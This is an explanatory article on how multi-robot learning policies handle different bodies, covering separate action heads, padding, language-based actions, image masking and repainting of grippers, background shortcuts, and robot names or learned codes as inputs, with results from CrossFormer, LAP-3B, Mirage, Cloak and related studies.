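A seven-number action for an arm and gripper can't control a four-legged robot. *Scaling Cross-Embodied Learning* (Doshi, Walke and colleagues, 2024) introduced CrossFormer, a policy trained on 900,000 trajectories from 20 embodiments, including arms, wheeled robots and the four-legged Unitree Go1. Its shared network has four action heads, so the actions don't all have to fit one format.

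| Action head | Numbers per action | What the numbers specify | Actions predicted at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single arm | 7 | Change in gripper position and orientation, and grip | 4 |
| Navigation | 2 | A waypoint relative to the robot | 4 |
| Two arms | 14 | Joint positions of both arms | 100 |
| Four legs | 12 | Joint positions of the legs | 1 |

CrossFormer turns camera images and joint readings into a sequence of tokens, which are small blocks of numbers, and processes them with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The sequence also contains "readout" tokens, which carry no observations. The transformer computes an output for each readout token from the tokens before it, and an action head converts these outputs into commands. Each head has its own readout tokens at their own fixed place in the sequence.

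In the tests, the experimenters chose which head's actions reached the motors. They used the single-arm head for a WidowX or a Franka, the two-arm head for an ALOHA, and so on. The training layout includes the readout tokens for all four heads in every sequence, so the network can compute actions for each head without having to identify whether it is controlling a robot dog or an arm.

Doshi and colleagues consider packing the tokens tightly, as DeepMind's earlier multi-purpose model Gato did, instead of giving them fixed places. This would save memory, but the network "would need to infer the embodiment purely from the observations" to produce the right type of action. They add that this could be hard, since a wheeled robot's camera and a camera on an arm's wrist can return similar pictures, and that the tight layout might need a prefix naming the robot. The fixed places identify the robot,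 as that prefix would. The pattern of empty input slots also identifies it, because only the dog fills the slot for leg readings.

The choice of head only partly identifies the body. In CrossFormer, the WidowX and the Franka share the single-arm head, and the network has no input for a single arm's joint readings. It can therefore treat the two arms differently only because of the images or the task description, much as in RT-X.

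CrossFormer succeeded in 73% of attempts on average across its robots, compared with 67% for the same type of network trained on one robot's data at a time. The best earlier methods, most of them tuned to a particular robot, averaged 51%, excluding the Go1, for which there was no suitable comparison. Despite the six-point gain over single-robot training, Doshi and colleagues conclude only that pooling the data did no harm, and say that their results "do not yet show significant positive transfer across embodiments". The separate heads may have prevented one robot's data from interfering with learning for another, while doing little to promote transfer between them.

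Doshi and colleagues also compared CrossFormer with an earlier policy whose developers had aligned the actions of arms and wheeled robots by hand. CrossFormer did three times as well overall, and they infer that such alignment isn't necessary. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of alignment, because the older policy could also take only one camera view at a time. It failed every attempt with the WidowX, and they suspect its handling of camera views was the cause.

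The Tello, a small quadcopter, was not in CrossFormer's training data. The experimenters connected it to the navigation head, which outputs two numbers that give a point on a flat plane. They held the aircraft at a constant height, so the network did not have to handle the main difference between flying and rolling, and the Tello's flight controller controlled the rotors. The test had only one trial in each of three places. It illustrates that a new robot can do without a new module when an engineer can make it accept an existing kind of command.

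Octo, an earlier policy that gave CrossFormer the idea of readout tokens, was trained only on single arms. He and Xu report that engineers can adapt Octo to new sensors and action types within hours. This adaptation involves further training on the new robot, so whoever adds the module also produces new weights.

### Input modules and padded lists

Robots also differ in their sensors, so engineers can put robot-specific modules at the input end too. HPT, which He and Xu describe, gives every kind of robot its own "stem", a module that converts that robot's readings into a common format for a shared trunk. HPT improved performance on unseen tasks by more than 20%. Zha and colleagues explain that other policies learn separate projectors (small layers that convert a list of numbers of one length into a list of another) for each robot's state or actions, or use separate action heads. They place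 NVIDIA's GR00T N1, a model for humanoids, in this group.

In such a system the installer picks the module that matches the robot, much as they would pick the cable. A stem can either hide the robot's identity from the trunk or reveal it. Two robots' stems might convert quite different joint readings into the same internal numbers when both grippers are above a cup, so the trunk couldn't distinguish the robots and wouldn't need to. Or each stem might leave a recognisable pattern in everything it passes on, which would give the trunk a robot label that nobody deliberately supplied. Training determines which of these happens, since the architecture is the same in both cases.

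Zha and colleagues call padding the most straightforward approach. Engineers make the output list long enough for the robot with the most joints and fill the unused places with zeros. If the list has 14 places, a six-joint arm uses six of them, and software discards the other eight before they reach the arm. The installer doesn't select a module, but somebody still has to specify which outputs each robot uses.

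Padding makes the lists equally long, but the same entry can still mean different things on different robots. The third may hold an elbow angle on one robot and a shoulder angle on another. If the engineers also pad the joint readings with zeros, a network can easily learn to infer the number of joints from those zeros, since a working joint rarely stays at exactly zero for long. The joint count won't distinguish two six-joint arms with links of different lengths.

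Some mistakes with these approaches are easier to catch than others. Sending a 14-number action to an arm that expects seven will usually cause an error message, but using the wrong scaling range, or the wrong projector of the right size, will not, and the first sign of trouble is a gripper in the wrong place.

A new robot has no stem, projector or head of its own. Zha and colleagues say that policies of this type typically need further training before they can control a new robot. He and Xu describe a partial remedy, UniAct, which learns a shared set of basic behaviours and converts them into commands with a small decoder for each robot. A decoder takes less training than a whole policy, but each new robot still needs its own decoder.

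### The same small network at every joint

Engineers can also attach modules to joints instead of to whole robots. *Shared Modular Policies*, a 2020 system that He and Xu include in their survey, places a copy of one small network at every actuator, so a creature with nine joints runs nine copies with identical weights. Each copy controls its own joint and coordinates with its neighbours by exchanging messages. The policy controlled simulated bodies of many shapes, including shapes absent from its training.

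There is only one module, so none has to be selected for a particular body. The information about the body is in the wiring, which determines how many copies of the module run and which of them exchange messages. Describing the creature to the simulator therefore also describes it to the policy. A similar question arises for individual joints, because the copies at a knee and a hip run the same weights but need different commands. These copies can differ only in the inputs they receive from their own joint and from their neighbours.

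When messages follow the body's structure, a signal from a foot touching the ground must pass through every joint in between before it can affect an arm on the far side of the body. He and Xu report a 2021 criticism of this design by Kurin and colleagues, who replaced the message-passing with a transformer in which every limb can use information from every other limb directly. The transformer matched or beat the older methods on the same tests, and Kurin and colleagues traced the older methods' weakness to the many steps between distant joints. Wiring a controller to match the body is thus a natural way to represent the body's shape, but not necessarily an efficient one.

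### Actions put into words

LAP-3B, which moved three unfamiliar arms without further training, has no robot-specific module. Zha and colleagues removed as many differences between the robots as they could before the data reached the network.

Zha and colleagues first used a shared convention for directions, in which positive $x$ means forward, positive $y$ means left and positive $z$ means up. Most of the datasets already followed it, and they converted rotations where the conventions differed. "Forward" could still be relative to the robot's base or to the gripper, so they used each frame for half of the training examples and named the frame, but not the robot, in the prompt.

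They also used one scale for every arm, including arms that contributed no data. It runs from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the whole training collection. In the example of P and Q, two grippers 1 cm from a cup would now need the same number. Computing a separate range for each robot has another drawback, which is that a new robot has no range until someone has recorded its movements.

A program then turned the recorded movements into phrases such as "move forward 5 cm", each made of a verb, a direction, a whole number and a unit. A phrase gives the total movement over a short period. During training, the large part of LAP-3B, originally a model of images and text, learns to predict these phrases. A smaller network, the action expert, learns to produce the precise movements using the large part's internal states. Zha and colleagues stop the action expert's training signal from altering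 the large part, so that part learns about movement only through words.

When LAP-3B controls a robot, only its action expert produces output, and it outputs numbers because writing phrases would be too slow. The language affects what the large network learns, so the robot never has to interpret an English command like "move forward 5 cm" while moving.

To test whether the words mattered, Zha and colleagues trained other versions with the same architecture and data but different ways of presenting actions. One learned compressed action codes that have no meaning in English, and another gave the large network no training on actions. On the familiar Franka, LAP-3B beat both by about 15 percentage points. On the three unfamiliar arms, it did about twice as well as the best alternative. A version that learned to write actions as digits ended up predicting almost no movement, as did the squared-error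 policy for robots A and B. But Zha and colleagues attribute the digit version's failure to noisy and varied data, not to a conflict between bodies.

These comparisons support the claim that language helps. But the best alternative still completed a fair share of its attempts on arms where the published models completed none. It shared LAP-3B's data mixture and everything else except how actions were presented, so one or more of those shared features probably helped as well. The common scale and gripper-based coordinates are obvious candidates, but Zha and colleagues did not test them separately.

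The differences were much smaller when Zha and colleagues measured prediction error instead of success. On recordings from unfamiliar robots, LAP-3B's average error was 0.151, against 0.168 and 0.189 for the two main alternatives. Evidently, a small improvement in average prediction can make a large difference to whether the gripper closes on the cup. They also plotted the networks' internal states in two dimensions. The points for unfamiliar robots largely overlapped with those for familiar ones in LAP-3B, but much less in the version with compressed codes. They took this as a sign that LAP-3B's representations depend less on the body, though a two-dimensional plot can hide differences that a classifier would find.

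All of these tests used single arms and fairly simple tasks. Zha and colleagues trained LAP-3B further on the YAM to hang a roll of tape on a rack, and with 20 demonstrations it reached about half of the maximum score for task progress.

### Removing the body on purpose

*Deleting Body Information from the Action Interface Causes Zero-Shot Transfer* (preprint, July 2026) proposes a general explanation for results like LAP's. The action interface is what the part of a system that decides what to do sends to the part that moves the motors. According to the preprint, in the first half of 2026 every system that controlled unfamiliar arms without further training had removed information about the body from this interface. LAP did so with language. Others collected data with handheld devices, masked the gripper or used an abstract code for the intended contact with the object.

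A feature shared by many successful systems did not necessarily cause their success. The preprint therefore describes an experiment with five arms for training and five held back for testing, on a test-bed that controls the scene so that the surroundings don't reveal which robot is in use. An interface that described only the gripper's movement worked on the held-back arms. Gradually adding body information back to the interface made transfer fail once the amount passed a threshold. The gap between the two conditions was 0.157 and appeared on all five held-back arms. Adding the robot's identity made the results worse.

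Giving a network the robot's name can hurt its performance on an arm held out of training. A network that has learned a separate response to each of the five training arms' names, such as Franka or Kinova, has not learned how to respond to a sixth, and it may have neglected what the five arms have in common. A network without the names has to rely on those common features. An additional input can't raise the lowest achievable loss, but that result applies to an ideal network tested on the same mixture of robots that supplied its training data, and a held-out arm is outside that mixture.

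The preprint's results are less favorable to language than LAP's. With the body equally well hidden and the same information available, a structured symbolic code beat language by 0.109, and its lead grew in longer tasks. An abstract numerical code with little capacity was too imprecise for the task. Language may therefore be a good way to remove the body from the interface, particularly for a model already trained on text, but it doesn't appear to be the best way in every setting.

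The preprint also examines a published VLA, using rendered images that swap one robot for another in the same scene. Most of the information about the body that the model seemed to contain came from the scene's appearance. Some remained when the scene was held constant, but it had little influence on the model's actions. The preprint concludes that a network's internal states can contain information about the robot that hardly affects its commands.

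When a policy's output format leaves out the details of the body, each arm's controller works out the joint movements. This can help only if the robots have something in common for the outputs to describe, as two arms with grippers do. CrossFormer's robot dog and two-armed ALOHA have no such common description, so Doshi and colleagues gave them separate heads.

### Google's current models

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models are among the most capable cross-embodiment policies, but the company has published less about how they handle different bodies. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini Robotics 1.5 could perform tasks on the humanoid Apollo and a two-armed Franka that had been demonstrated only on the two-armed ALOHA 2 during training, and vice versa, without being specialised for each robot. This resembles the RT-X result with the WidowX and the Google Robot, but the bodies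 differ considerably more. The Gemini result is compatible with a robot label, separate output modules or a network that recognises the robot from its sensors.

In her July 2026 announcement of Gemini Robotics 2, Parada attributes the smaller on-device model's quick adaptation to "motion transfer" techniques carried over from version 1.5. She doesn't explain how these techniques work, or how the main model gets the information that it is controlling a humanoid with five-fingered hands and not a pair of arms with grippers. The model card for the on-device version (Google DeepMind, 2026) lists text, images and numerical proprioception as inputs, and numerical robot actions as outputs. It has no separate entry for a robot label, but the text could include the robot's name. The joint readings alone might also be enough to distinguish a humanoid from a pair of arms.

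The journalist 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, describes a trial of the newer Gemini Robotics 2.5 on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. An Apollo 2 humanoid picked metal brackets from bins and placed them in order in a container. Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled its arms and hands while a second Gemini model kept track of the task. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, but Google did not disclose the number of attempts. 宋 does not explain how the model distinguishes one body from another.

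The trial would not settle that question in any case. Jeff Cardenas, the head of Apollo's maker, Apptronik, told 宋's readers that a few weeks of additional training had markedly improved the model's performance, and that little of the improvement was lost on the real production line. Engineers had therefore already adapted the factory robot's weights to its work, so its 96% does not measure what the shared model could do with an Apollo it had not been trained on.

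## What cameras and joint sensors reveal about the body

Some policies, such as RT-X and LAP-3B, receive no robot label and share all their modules between robots. They can treat two robots differently only if their other inputs differ. Camera images and joint readings usually differ in many ways, but many of these differences have more to do with the laboratory than with the robot.

### Cues from the robot and cues from the room

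An external camera beside the table usually shows the arm's colour, proportions and gripper. A camera on the robot's wrist shows the gripper's fingers in nearly every frame, always in about the same place. Either view also shows roughly where the camera is, since a table looks different from above and from the side. The external camera also shows the wall and the bench. If it shows several arms, the policy has to work out which one it controls.

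The number of joint readings shows how many joints the robot has, and their ranges can further narrow down which robot it is. The Franka's fourth joint bends only one way, so its reading is always negative, and a positive fourth reading rules out a Franka. Converting the joint readings to a gripper position removes most of these cues, but a gripper 80 cm from its base still can't belong to a short arm.

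If a robot moved to another building, it would keep its proportions and joint limits, which are cues from its body, but leave behind the wall in the background, which is a cue from its surroundings. A wrist camera would move with the robot, but a camera on a tripod might not.

Even a visible feature of the robot itself may have nothing to do with how the robot moves. A longer forearm changes both the picture and the joint angles needed to reach a cup, whereas white paint changes only the picture. The paint therefore helps a policy only if the white robots in the training data also happened to need different commands from the others.

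### Why the background can stand in for the robot

In pooled data, the room often reveals which robot is in use. Ji, Polavaram and colleagues (2025) report in *OXE-AugE* that most datasets in Open X-Embodiment pair a single robot with a fixed environment. Four robot types supply over 85% of the real trajectories, and many others appear in only one or two datasets. Yang and colleagues point out that the room then also reveals the controller settings, which a picture of the arm can't show.

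Split the observation into the robot's appearance $c$ and the background $g$. If every robot looks different and has its own laboratory, then for every picture in the training data

$$p(b \mid c, g) = p(b \mid c) = p(b \mid g).$$

The training data contain no picture of a YAM in the Franka's laboratory, so a network that identifies the robot only from the laboratory wall can reach the same training loss as one that identifies it only from the arm. The two networks would behave differently if someone put a YAM in that laboratory.

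Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, calculate how strongly this kind of accident ties scenery to tasks. Take two equally large datasets that share no tasks and no scenery, and suppose that task and scenery vary independently within each. The scenery then reveals which dataset a picture came from, which is worth one bit of information about the task. Relative to the average of the entropies of task and scenery, this is

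$$\bar{I} = \frac{4}{C + 4},$$

where $C$ is the sum of four entropies, those of task and of scenery in each dataset. With one task and one scene per dataset, $C$ is zero and the scene predicts the task perfectly. With four equally common tasks and four equally common scenes in each, $C$ is 8 bits and the ratio falls to a third. The one bit is still there, however. More variety within each laboratory dilutes the shortcut, but removing it takes overlap between laboratories.

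Xing and colleagues compared the first images of recordings from 27 of the datasets in Open X-Embodiment. They found far less variety within each dataset than in ordinary image collections, and the datasets formed separate clusters in a two-dimensional plot.

### Tests that change the viewpoint or the scene

Xing and colleagues also looked for the shortcut in three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment. In simulation, they told the policies to put a spoon on a towel, a task from the Bridge dataset. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in the data from Google's robot. Xing and colleagues attribute this to the policies relying on the images instead of the instruction.

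Xing and colleagues then created the shortcut deliberately on a real arm with two cameras. They further trained π0, a published VLA, on demonstrations of one instruction filmed only by camera A and demonstrations of another filmed only by camera B. Given B's instruction and A's view, the policy carried out A's task. It succeeded in only 20% of trials that paired an instruction with the other camera's view. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed by both cameras, raised success in these trials to 75%, and the policy stopped doing the wrong task. Using software to generate each camera's view from the other's images raised success from 20% to 55%.

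More viewpoints don't always help. In a simulated version, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten, but no two tasks shared a viewpoint. One policy's success on new combinations of task and viewpoint dropped to zero, because each viewpoint now identified a task.

The two-camera test used the same robot throughout, so the viewpoint served as a cue to the task, not to the body. A network that follows the camera position over an explicit instruction could presumably also use it to determine how to move a particular arm, but that is an extrapolation. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish which cues the policies trained on Open X-Embodiment actually use.

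A policy that turns pictures into movements needs to know where its camera is, because "left in the image" can be any direction in the room. Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, using six simulated tasks, each with a fixed and a randomised scene. In the fixed scenes, policies that did not receive the camera's position often inferred it from the static background. This stopped working when the workspace or the camera moved, and supplying the camera's position as an input restored performance.

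The July 2026 preprint on action interfaces supports this too. It found that most of the information a published VLA appeared to have about the robot's body came from the scene.

### Hiding the robot from a video predictor

Other researchers have changed the robot's appearance but not the scene, usually to make a policy work on a new robot. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021) did this in *Know Thyself* for a controller that plans by predicting video. The controller predicts the next camera images for each candidate action and picks the action whose predicted outcome looks most like a picture of the goal.

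Researchers trained a video predictor on one small arm, the WidowX200, and then used it to push objects with a Franka arm. An ordinary predictor drew the WidowX200 on top of the Franka because its training videos showed no other robot, and the controller failed all 30 attempts.

Hu and colleagues' remedy uses the joint readings, the robot's known shape and the camera's position, all of which engineers already have, to work out which pixels show the robot. Software blacks out those pixels, and a separate formula calculates how the robot will move, so the network only has to predict what happens to the objects. The comparison with the goal picture also leaves out the robot. With these changes, the controller succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts on the Franka.

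Hu and colleagues call this "robot-aware" control, but most of the information about the robot's body is in the geometric model outside the network. The network still receives the robot's silhouette and gripper position, from which it could learn something about the body. Training on several robots also raised the ordinary predictor's score from 0 to 11 out of 30 and the robot-aware predictor's from 22 to 27.

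### Repainting one robot as another

Chen, Hari and colleagues (2024), in *Mirage*, first measured how much of the difficulty of switching robots is visual. They gave simulated policies the exact positions of the gripper and objects, with no images. A policy trained on a Franka stacked blocks 95% of the time on that arm and 94% to 96% of the time on five other arms fitted with the Franka's gripper. The arm mattered more in a task that required a precise fit, where success was 81% on the Franka but 34% on a Kinova. Policies that also used images did much worse on new arms even at stacking, succeeding 17% of the time on a UR5e with the Franka's gripper.

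Mirage repaints the new robot as the old one while the policy is running. For each camera image, the software removes the pixels that show the new robot and fills the hole from the surrounding picture. It then works out the joint angles that would put the old robot's gripper in the same place, renders the old robot in that pose and pastes it in. The policy receives a picture of the robot it trained on, and the new robot's controller moves its own gripper to wherever the old robot's would have gone. On the stacking task, repainting raised success from 17% to 84%, compared with 97% for a perfect rendering of the old robot.

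On real robots, the gripper readings caused trouble too, because the Franka and the UR5 measured the gripper's rotation from directions 90 degrees apart. Chen and colleagues tested the two corrections separately with a policy that had learned on a Franka to put a toy tiger in a bowl:

| Correction applied on the UR5 | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Repainted images only | 0% |
| Converted gripper readings only | 50% |
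| Both | 90% |

On three harder tasks, neither correction alone produced any successes, but the two together gave success rates of 30% to 60%. A version of the tiger policy that used only images reached 60% with repainting alone, so the unconverted gripper readings had evidently caused the other version to fail.

Mirage needs an accurate robot model and camera position every time the robot runs. In *RoVi-Aug*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) instead repainted the robot in the training data. Image-generating models cut the robot out of each training picture, turn it into a different robot in the same pose and paste it back. Another model redraws the scene from other viewpoints. The researchers tested transfer between a Franka and a UR5 on five tasks. Policies trained on unaltered pictures failed every attempt on four of the tasks and succeeded 40% of the time on the fifth. Policies trained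 on the repainted pictures succeeded between 30% and 100% of the time.

When a policy is trained on both the original and the repainted pictures, the same scene and recorded movement appear with two different robots. The robot's appearance then no longer helps predict the action, so training encourages the network to ignore it. However, the network gets no practice in adjusting to differences between robots that should change the action. If robots A and B had opposite sign conventions, repainting A's demonstrations as B would pair every picture of B with the wrong command. RoVi-Aug avoids this by first converting the robots' gripper positions and actions to a common frame. It also assumes that the grippers have similar shapes and functions.

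### Repainting at scale

Ji and colleagues applied the idea to 16 of the Open X-Embodiment datasets, replacing the robot in each dataset's images with up to nine others. The expanded collection has more than 4.4 million trajectories, over three times as many as the original. They render each new robot in a simulator, which keeps its gripper in the recorded position. When they used RoVi-Aug's image-generating method for comparison, the trained policies did 27% to 30% worse, and some of the generated grippers were in the wrong place.

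The real-world tests used OpenVLA and π0, both trained further on the repainted data, for four tabletop tasks on a Franka. With the full set of robots in that data, average success was 24% higher for OpenVLA and 45% higher for π0 than after further training on unaltered data. When the gripper was fitted with coloured pads that appeared nowhere in the repainted data, OpenVLA succeeded 75% of the time and π0 82%.

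The simulated experiments help explain the gains. Policies trained on more repainted robots did better on a robot that was not among them, often about as well as policies trained on repainted pictures of that robot. But they also did better on the original Franka when Ji and colleagues changed the lighting or covered parts of the picture with black rectangles. The Franka's body had not changed, so this improvement can't have come from better information about which body the policy controlled. Ji and colleagues suggest that variety makes the network rely more on the positions of the gripper and object and less on incidental features such as the arm's colour.

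Repainting the robot in camera images is not enough when bodies need different movements. In *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer*, Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026) separately varied the camera viewpoint, the robot's appearance and the shape of its gripper and arm. Varied data worked well for viewpoint and appearance. For differences in shape, the largest gains came from paired demonstrations, in which two robots do the same task with the same objects in the same scene. The policy then cannot identify the robot from its surroundings, and the two recordings show how the movements differ. The policy also received a robot label, so its success does not show that it could have recognised the robots from sensors alone.

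### Cloak

In *Cloak*, Piseno, Tevet and Liu (2026) hide the gripper from the wrist camera without painting anything in its place. They argue that the gripper's appearance is the main obstacle to using a policy on a new robot, and that earlier successes had largely avoided this obstacle. They note that LAP-3B's test grippers all had two parallel jaws and the same colour.

The policy is a version of π0.5, a successor to π0, trained further on about 70,000 recordings of a single robot, a Franka with a two-jawed Robotiq gripper. It receives a wrist image, an external image and the Franka's joint readings, and it outputs joint positions for the arm.

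As in *Know Thyself*, software computes which pixels show the gripper from the joint readings, the gripper's known shape and the camera's position. The part of the network that processes images divides the wrist picture into 256 square patches, and each patch gathers information from the others by attention, a kind of weighted average. If $s_{ij}$ is the score that the network gives patch $j$ as a source of information for patch $i$, the weight is

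$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij} + A_j)}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik} + A_k)},$$

where $A_j$ is normally zero. Cloak sets it to minus infinity if the gripper covers more than half of patch $j$. The weight is then exactly zero, so nothing in that patch can affect the rest of the network.

The shape of the hidden region could still indicate the gripper, so Piseno and colleagues randomly distort it during training by attaching one or two rounded bars to its edge and cutting one or two discs out of it. The cut-outs would expose parts of the gripper, so they first cover the gripper with a shifted copy of the same picture. When the robot is in use, they hide the new gripper's actual outline without these distortions.

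The joint readings and commands also need converting, because the network works only with a Franka's joints. Piseno and colleagues choose two fingertips on each robot. Software calculates where the network's output would put the Franka's fingertips, then finds joint positions that put the new robot's fingertips in the same places. For the next input, it takes the new robot's fingertip positions and finds the Franka joint readings that would match them. The network therefore receives joint readings and outputs commands for a Franka with a Robotiq gripper, whichever robot is in use.

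They tested four robots on four kinds of task, such as putting a block in a bowl or folding a towel, with 48 trials per robot for each policy. The scores show how far through the stages of a task each policy got, on average:

| Robot | Cloak | π0.5 without masking | LAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka, original gripper | 88% | 89% | 88% |
| Franka, unfamiliar two-jawed gripper | 85% | 69% | 61% |
| YAM arm and gripper | 86% | 70% | 69% |
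| Franka, five-fingered Sharpa hand | 82% | 54% | 60% |

Hiding the gripper barely reduced performance on the original robot and helped most on the hand. The gap on the hand is wider when only fully completed trials are counted: 62.5% with Cloak, against 16.7% for unmasked π0.5 and 31.2% for LAP. The comparison with π0.5 is cleaner because that policy used the same fingertip conversion and differed only in the masking. For LAP, Piseno and colleagues had to write some of the code for the new robots themselves.

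The distorted outlines mattered. A version trained with the original gripper's exact outline reached only 65% on the hand. Another version borrowed from *Shadow* (2025), a method that covers the old and new robots with a combined silhouette and so requires knowing the new robot in advance. It reached 72%, even though its training had included the hand's outline. A version without the wrist camera reached only 38% on the hand and 37% on the original gripper, because the policy needed a view of the objects near its fingers.

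Piseno and colleagues conclude that masking, rather than aligning the action interface, lets a policy transfer between robots. Their results support masking's importance, but every version they tested on a new robot also converted the policy's movements in some way. Mirage's tests on the UR5 suggest that a policy that receives joint or gripper readings, as Cloak's does, needs both image editing and movement conversion. Repainting the images alone did not help policies with such readings, but it did help policies that used only images.

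The five-fingered hand is also more like a two-jaw gripper than it sounds. Its thumb and middle finger act as the jaws, and it opens and closes between two preset positions. Piseno and colleagues built a camera mount that put the fingers in roughly the same part of the image as the original gripper. They don't claim that the policy can use the hand's dexterity.

### What failure with a new gripper shows

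The success of Cloak and Mirage does not establish that policies recognise their bodies by looking at the gripper. When unmasked π0.5 fails with the Sharpa hand, it may have misidentified the hand as another robot's and moved accordingly. Alternatively, the image may be so unlike those in training that the policy processes it badly and locates the block incorrectly. Hiding or repainting the gripper would help in either case.

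Unfamiliarity is the more natural explanation in both Mirage and *Cloak*. Mirage's policies had each trained on one robot, so they had no chance to learn that different-looking robots need different commands. The Franka recordings used in *Cloak* offered no such chance either, although π0.5 had trained on other robots before that. The fingertip conversion also made Franka commands the right output for every robot in *Cloak*'s tests, so identifying the hand correctly would not have helped.

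Another control makes the camera image unfamiliar while keeping the arm and gripper the same. In the RoVi-Aug experiments, Chen and colleagues trained a Franka policy that put a toy tiger in a bowl in all ten attempts. When they moved the camera by 10 cm and turned it by 20 degrees, the policy failed all ten. A complete failure after a gripper swap is therefore weak evidence that the policy had been using the gripper to identify its body, since the unfamiliar image alone could cause the failure.

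A more decisive test would exchange familiar cues and examine the resulting error. Suppose a network has trained on silver robot A and white robot B, which need commands of +2 cm and −2 cm for the same cup. An experimenter repaints A to look like B and leaves the room unchanged. If the network uses the robot's appearance to choose between the conventions, its command should flip to −2 cm. If it uses the room, the command should flip only when the background changes to B's. An unfamiliar image might also produce a poor command, but there is no particular reason to expect that command to match B's.

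Xing and colleagues ran this kind of test for tasks by swapping camera views. Both views and both instructions were familiar, and the arm carried out a recognisable but wrong task. The July 2026 preprint came closest to such a test for bodies. It swapped the rendered robot in a fixed scene and found little effect on the model's actions. That result is hard to interpret without knowing how much the correct commands for the swapped robots differed. If both robots needed nearly the same command, even a policy that recognised them perfectly would have changed its actions very little.

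## Robot names, learned codes and body descriptions as inputs

Engineers can also give a policy information about its body directly, as an arbitrary name such as "robot 7", a physical description, or a learned code, which is a list of numbers learned separately for each robot during training. Any of these can distinguish the robots in the training data, but the choice between them matters when the policy controls a robot that was not in that data.

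### What carries over to a new robot

Suppose three training robots move 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 times as far as commanded. To reach a cup, a policy has to divide the measured distance by that number, which means multiplying it by about 1.43, 1 and 0.77. If the network receives only each robot's name, it can learn a multiplier for each of the three names, but it has none for a fourth, so its response to a new robot is largely accidental. If it receives the number instead, it can learn how the multiplier depends on that number and give a reasonable answer for a new robot at 0.85, which needs a multiplier of about 1.18.

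Three robots aren't enough to determine that relation, though. A straight line through the first and last robots' multipliers also fits the middle robot to within 10%. For the robot at 0.85, the line gives 1.26, which is close enough if a camera corrects the remaining error. For a robot that moves twice as far as commanded, the right multiplier is 0.5, but the line gives zero, so the gripper never moves. A description makes transfer to a new robot possible, but the network must still train on enough different bodies to learn what the numbers mean.

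A robot's name is typically a learned code too, because the network converts it into numbers by looking up a row in a table, and training adjusts that row. A name is different if the model has already learned something about it. For example, a VLA's starting model may have learned about the name "Franka" from web text, unlike "robot 7". Learned codes have a practical advantage for new robots because engineers can add a row and train it without changing the shared weights.

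If the input is a robot name, whoever installs the robot only has to enter the right one. A new learned code requires data from the new robot and a training run. A body description requires measurements. Manufacturers usually publish a robot's geometry in a standard file format called URDF, but friction and damping are hard to measure and can change over time.

Two identical Frankas have the same physical description, so only a name or something similar can tell them apart. CHORUS, a policy for several robots in one scene, uses a prompt for this.

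### An early comparison

In *Hardware Conditioned Policies for Multi-Robot Transfer Learning*, Chen, Murali and Gupta (2018) tried both a description of the robot's body and a learned code as policy inputs. They simulated nine types of arm with five, six or seven joints, and varied the link lengths, masses and friction within each type. The policy also received joint angles and velocities, and it output a torque for every joint, with no low-level controller to compensate for differences between the arms.

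Their description gives six numbers for each pair of neighbouring joints, three for the displacement between them and three for the rotation. A seven-joint arm takes 48 numbers, counting the base and the gripper. The tasks were to reach a point in space and to push a peg into a hole. A network trained on all the arms without the description failed to learn a common policy, because the same torques in the same state moved different arms differently. With the description, it learned both tasks and could control types of arm it had not trained on, though it needed further training to do well with some of them.

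The description left out friction, damping and mass. For tasks where these matter, Chen and colleagues gave every robot a code $v$ with random starting values and let training improve it along with the network's weights $\theta$:

$$v \leftarrow v - \alpha \nabla_v L(v, \theta).$$

Here $L$ is the training loss and $\alpha$ is the size of each adjustment. The gradient $\nabla_v L$ shows how a small change in the code would change the loss. A robot's code changes only in response to that robot's own attempts, so it comes to encode whatever information about that robot helps the policy. Nobody has to measure anything or decide which properties matter. Policies with learned codes did about as well as policies that received all the simulated robots' physical properties. But a new robot's code is random until the robot has practised.

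### Soft prompts in current models

Recent VLAs use learned codes called "soft prompts". A transformer receives an instruction as a sequence of vectors, roughly one per word. A soft prompt adds vectors that stand for no word and whose values are learned in training. Zha and colleagues describe X-VLA, a VLA that conditions its policy on a separate soft prompt for each embodiment. As with the 2018 codes, a robot that was not in training has no soft prompt of its own, so engineers must either borrow another robot's or train a new one.

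Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *X-DiffVLA*, borrowed X-VLA's soft prompts for a policy that controls two kinds of two-fingered gripper and a dexterous hand. They then removed parts of the system to measure what each contributed, using 30 simulated household tasks for each gripper or hand:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Complete X-DiffVLA | 64.5% |
| Without soft prompts | 62.3% |
| Without robot-specific noise | 43.5% |
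| Without any of the additions | 40.8% |

Removing the soft prompts cost 2.2 percentage points. Each figure rests on 1,800 attempts, so chance alone could produce a gap of that size.

The robot's identity was also available from other sources, so the small loss doesn't mean that the policy could do without it. X-DiffVLA is a diffusion policy, and Li and colleagues set the amount of noise separately for each robot, so the noise works as a second label. The policy also had images and joint readings. The 21-point loss without the robot-specific noise is equally hard to interpret, because that noise also varies between parts of the body, such as the arm and the fingers. Some of its benefit may come from treating those parts differently rather than from telling robots apart.

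X-VLA itself succeeded 47.6% of the time on the same tasks, compared with 42.7% for π0 and 49.2% for π0.5. Neither π0 nor π0.5 uses soft prompts in this way, but the three models differ in so many other respects that the ranking is weak evidence of the prompts' effect.

### When a description makes a policy worse

Reinforcement learning often trains two networks together. The policy chooses actions, and the value function predicts how much reward will follow, which gives a baseline for judging whether an action turned out better than expected. Only the policy runs on the robot after training, so engineers can give a body description to the value function alone. The description then improves training without making the policy depend on it.

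In *H-Zero*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared these options for a walking policy. They trained it in simulation on three humanoids and tested it on eight other humanoids and three four-legged robots standing upright. The description included joint limits, link lengths, masses and motor strength. Each robot's score was the fraction of the allotted time that the policy kept it going.

| What received the body description | Mean score on the eleven new robots |
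|---|---|
| Value function only | 0.58 |
| Nothing | 0.42 |
| Policy | 0.25 |

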